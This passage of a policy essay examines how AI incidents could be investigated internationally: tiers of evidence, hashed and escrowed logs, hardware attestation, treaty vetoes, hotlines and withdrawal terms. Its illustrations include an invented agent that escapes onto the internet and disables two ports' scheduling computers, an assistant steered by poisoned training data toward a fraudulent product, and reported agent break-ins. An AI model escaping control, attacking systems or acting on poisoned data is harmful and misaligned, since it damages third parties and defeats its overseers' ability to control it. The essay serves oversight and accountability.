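| Deployer, a business using another company's model (grey box) | Prompts, logs, records of tool use and the documents the model consulted | How the incident unfolded, and whether the inputs or tools explain it | Medium |
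| Outsider (black box) | Inputs, outputs and their timing | That the system behaves harmfully, but rarely why | Low |

They illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the training data. The firm can rule out a suspicious document as the sole cause and show that its own checks ran as configured. The regulator can show the harmful pattern but cannot tell whether it came from the model or its inputs. By the time it asks, the developer has updated the model.

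The confidence levels are judgements about one imaginary case, and nobody has tested the scheme on a set of real investigations. "High" confidence is also relative, because methods for tracing a large model's behaviour to its training data are approximate. Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its break-ins.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears, starting with the most fragile:

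1. The working memory of the AI chips, which may last for less than one request.
2. The complete text given to the model, including instructions and retrieved documents.
3. Messages and commands in transit.
4. The memory of the computers running the agent software.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The document collections that the model searches, which people keep editing.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its stored memory.
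8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

The first few items are usually lost unless someone arranged before the incident to record them. The last two, the weights and training data, survive for years and often explain the most, but they normally stay with the developer. A withdrawal clause that only preserves evidence would therefore save them without letting anyone else examine them.

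Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as approvals, documented safeguards and the routes staff use to pass on concerns. The warnings OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach are a good reason to secure these records early.

### Depositing evidence before a dispute

A party that leaves cannot take back what it has already deposited with someone else. The least intrusive thing to deposit is a hash of a record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), prompted by the Hugging Face breach, proposes that a company's software record an agent's messages and commands, convert them to a standard format and compute a hash of each. The company files the hashes in an outside register, such as a blockchain, and keeps the records. An investigator who later receives a record can recompute its hash and compare it with the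 filed one. To limit the cost, the software can batch routine events under one hash and file important ones, such as an agent gaining new privileges, individually.

The register does not reveal what the records contain, which should make companies more willing to use it. But a matching hash shows only that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. If an agent falsifies a command before the software captures it, the hash will match the false version. Withdrawal causes a bigger problem, because the remaining parties have the hashes but not the records. They can detect edits only if the departing company hands over its log.

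For a deposit to remain useful after a company withdraws, it therefore has to include the records themselves. The company could send encrypted copies to a custodian and split the key among itself, the custodian and an investigation board, so that any two could open the files once an agreed condition was met. This would prevent the company from blocking access on its own and the board from opening the files on its own. The custodian would still be a tempting target for hackers, and the company would still decide what its software recorded.

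*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) addresses the last problem. An aircraft's flight recorder is trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. An agent's log is more like a logbook written by the crew, who may themselves be at fault. Sokolov proposes a security chip that measures which software is running, ideally including the exact model, and signs the result together with a hash of the agent's record.

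Sokolov tested the procedure on one workstation with an emulated chip. It accepted a correct set-up, flagged a swapped model, and rejected both an old signature and a forged record. A working version would supply a verifiable link between an incident and the exact version of the model involved, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun find missing. The test used a stand-in for the model and no real security hardware, so it shows only that the steps work together. Sokolov also acknowledges that the procedure shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the signatures. A Chinese investigator might not trust an American chip company, or vice versa.

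### Rights that come from a connection to the incident

Aviation's Annex 13 gives a state a place in an inquiry because of its connection to the aircraft, such as having registered or built it. An AI agreement could likewise give a place to the countries where the developer, the agent's operator, the cloud provider and the victim are based. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends shared investigation procedures that connect an event to the organisations responsible for the model, the hardware, their integration and any later changes, without requiring identical laws across countries. If the developer's country withdrew, the others would keep their places without further negotiation.

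The difficulty is proving that a developer was involved in an incident. An aircraft has a registration number painted on it, but Hugging Face did not know for about a week whose agents had attacked it. A developer that can plausibly deny involvement can also reject any rights that depend on that involvement. Signed records of the kind Sokolov describes would help, but only for companies that had adopted them.

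These rights also need a trigger that applies before the full damage is known. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that a developer may know its model's weights were stolen but not see the harm that follows elsewhere. If the trigger requires confirmed harm, it will come too late for other countries to act. They would escalate immediately after a theft of weights, a loss of control, or help with biological or similar weapons, and would also send alerts about near misses that reveal a risk other developers share. An early trigger will include some events that turn out to be minor, but this is acceptable if the first step is only to preserve evidence.

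### Removing the veto, or working around it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty deals more with forbidden development than with accidents, but it details how the United States and China might inspect each other's AI facilities.

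Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the treaty's Executive Council approved, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. A country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. However, the Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and could approve an inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

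The draft's inspections follow those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but with the opposite default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote to stop it. An AI body could borrow this rule or give a neutral chair the deciding vote. Scher and colleagues chose consensus because no such agreement would be viable without both countries, and a great power may well refuse to join a body that can outvote it. One compromise would allow vetoes over penalties but not over preserving or examining evidence.

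The other approach is to let each side carry on alone. After Russia used its veto, its opponents had to create replacement bodies, by majority vote for Syria and through a coalition for North Korea. The draft treaty avoids the delay of setting up new bodies by letting the United States and China each run their own verification effort from the start. Its technical staff must give both countries everything they receive, unfiltered. If the Council deadlocked, the two countries' investigators would at least start from the same records.

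They could still reach opposite conclusions, which would be dangerous under the draft because a party with credible evidence of forbidden development could take "protective actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues say that these would be a last resort and that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence. The threat would probably harm incident investigation, because a government faces a much larger C if it thinks a frank account of an accident could help justify an attack. An incident agreement should keep its findings separate from any such clause.

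### Keeping the hotline away from fault-finding

The draft treaty has a consultation procedure for suspicious events. A party that receives a question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation, and Scher and colleagues shortened this because digital developments spread quickly, though an AI agent can still do a lot of damage in 36 hours.

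The bigger problem is that the same question goes to the treaty's director-general and its Executive Council, which can eventually call for sanctions. Officials who know this will consult lawyers before answering. A duty officer on a separate hotline could answer within minutes. Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines between the American and Chinese governments among the steps that could begin at once, without a treaty.

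Keeping the hotline separate from the investigation requires a rule that investigators may not use a hotline message as evidence of fault. A government could abuse this rule by sending all its damaging facts over the hotline and then claiming protection for them, so the rule should protect the message but not the logs and orders behind it. Even then, the people who receive a warning will remember it and know what to ask for in the inquiry.

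### Duties that continue after exit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed the exit terms of major arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None of the treaties specified criteria for ending the agreement entirely. Their exit terms mainly dealt with a state that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

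Finke recommends that an agreement limiting the computing power used to train AI last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a period based on the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre. Finke wants members to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up, without being held back longer than necessary.

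Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. Throughout that time, the state would have to cooperate with inspectors and give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. They say this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties.

An investigation agreement could use Finke's reasoning but base the notice period on how long an inquiry takes. Four months' notice would cover the eight weeks that Anthropic first agreed on with METR, but not an inquiry that has to wait for new experiments or a court order.

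A safer agreement would keep a departing party bound in open cases. Finke notes that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, like the Geneva Conventions, keeps a state that withdraws during a war bound until that war ends. Similarly, a party leaving an AI agreement could stop cooperating on future incidents but would have to preserve evidence and answer questions about any incident that occurred before it gave notice. The agreement should also treat a long silence as withdrawal, so that a boycott starts the notice period.

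These duties depend on parties having reasons to obey them. Finke assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, and concludes that reputation would be the main reason for great powers to comply. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Many members still do not recognise its exit, but that has not stopped its weapons programme.

### An invented case

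Suppose a company in Country A is testing an agent that escapes onto the internet and disables the scheduling computers of two ports in Country B. On day two the company recognises its agent in the ports' description of the attack and offers to cooperate. By day nine it has shown investigators 200 transcripts, one of which suggests that an engineer saw a warning the week before. On day ten the company stops cooperating. The ports have their own server records, but the company has nearly all the other evidence and will delete the agent's logs on day 30 under its normal policy.

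Very little of an investigation under a private contract would survive the company's withdrawal. On terms like those METR had at OpenAI, the investigators could announce that the company had stopped cooperating on day ten, but they probably could not reveal what was in the transcript about the engineer. They might have a claim for breach of contract, but a court could easily take longer than 20 days to hear it. In the earlier example, if f were 0.2, the company would lose 70 by leaving and 100 by staying. The contract would be much stronger if the company's redaction right ended when it withdrew and a custodian held copies of the transcripts.

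An industry body would preserve the technical warning. Rivals that had received a description of the attack by day ten could keep testing their own models for the same behaviour, which might prevent the next incident. Under rules like the Frontier Model Forum's, though, they could not use the information to publish a finding about the company, and nobody could demand the missing logs. The ports would not be members and might learn nothing. The body's main leverage would be V, since it could stop sending the company warnings. But the other members would then lose the company's warnings, so they would hesitate to exclude a leading developer.

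A national board with subpoena power could do far more if it were in Country A. On day ten it could order the company to stop deleting logs, then demand the logs, access to the model and the engineer's testimony. The company could challenge the demands in court while the preservation order stayed in force. With f close to 1, the company would have little reason to stop cooperating. A board in Country B could question the ports and any cloud provider there, but it could not enforce a subpoena against a foreign company with no staff or property in the country. It might have to threaten the company's access to the local market instead.

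A duty to report incidents would not create such a board. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would have the federal government receive reports of high-risk incidents, according to PYMNTS. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a warning by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena that states may lack the resources and expertise to respond to a serious loss of control. The same lack of expertise would weaken a board that could subpoena evidence but had few people able to understand it.

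In an interstate commission, the parties would be Country A and Country B, so the company's refusal would matter less than its government's response. If Country A ordered the company to comply, the commission would have records from both the ports and the agent, which neither country's board could easily obtain alone. If Country A protected the company, the outcome would depend on the voting rule. Two equal delegations would probably write separate reports. A neutral chair could vote with Country B's members to find that the agent had disabled the computers and that the company had withheld its logs, but the commission still could not say whether the engineer had ignored a warning.

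The draft superintelligence treaty's timetable would be fast enough for this case. If Country B raised its concern on day ten, Country A would have to acknowledge it by day twelve and provide an explanation by day fifteen. If the Council approved an inspection on day fifteen, inspectors could enter by day sixteen, two weeks before the company deleted the logs. But if Country A sat on the Council, it could veto the inspection.

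A deposit made before the incident would improve the result under all four arrangements. The investigators would already have a way to obtain the transcripts on day ten, and the company, knowing this, might not have left. But it might also have reacted earlier, by recording less or telling engineers to discuss their concerns in person.

### Would investigations expose too many secrets?

Companies will object that depositing logs and letting investigators question staff could reveal secrets to rivals or foreign governments. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. Under that plan, inspectors would share only information relevant to the treaty, and both the requesting and the inspected country would have to approve the team. Either country could use this approval as another veto, so they would need to agree on a list of acceptable inspectors in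 advance.

The objection is a better reason to limit who may open a deposit than to refuse to make one. Most deposits would expire unread, and investigators could examine the rest on secure premises. The objection is stronger when the cause of an incident lies in a company's training methods. Investigators might then have to publish the finding without the evidence outsiders would need to check it, as METR did in part of its November report on Anthropic. Rival states may not let even a trusted investigator see such evidence.

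### Openly released models

In some incidents, no developer will be able to help, because the developer of an open-weight model may not know who is running it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems in use, and rated 15 as already having some basis in commercial technology. Those ratings assume that a major commercial provider is running the model, so they apply much less well to a copy on somebody's own computer.

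Investigators can at least run the public model without asking permission. But the operator may have retrained it, and Ansari notes that retraining can remove built-in safeguards. The operator also has the agent's instructions and logs.

If the agent ran on rented servers, the cloud provider may know who paid and when the servers were active, so rights based on a connection to the incident should cover cloud providers as well as developers. If it ran on private hardware, the victim's records may be the only evidence, and none of the designs here would add much to them.

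### States that protect their companies

A government can classify a company's logs, seize a deposit held on its territory, and order the company not to answer investigators. None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's study was adequate against a highly capable state that was itself running the AI system. A custodian in a neutral country would be harder to coerce, but the government could forbid its companies to use one.

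Employees might still talk to investigators after their government withdraws. The draft superintelligence treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, protect their families and offer them asylum. An incident agreement could copy these terms, though a government determined to shield a company would probably see them as encouraging employees to defect.

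In the staying condition, f is low for such a government and P does little to deter a great power, which leaves V, the value of what it would lose by leaving. The United States and China could try to raise V by exchanging evidence about minor incidents before a serious one occurs. A government that has already used the other side's logs to protect its own hospitals or ports would have a practical reason to keep answering questions.
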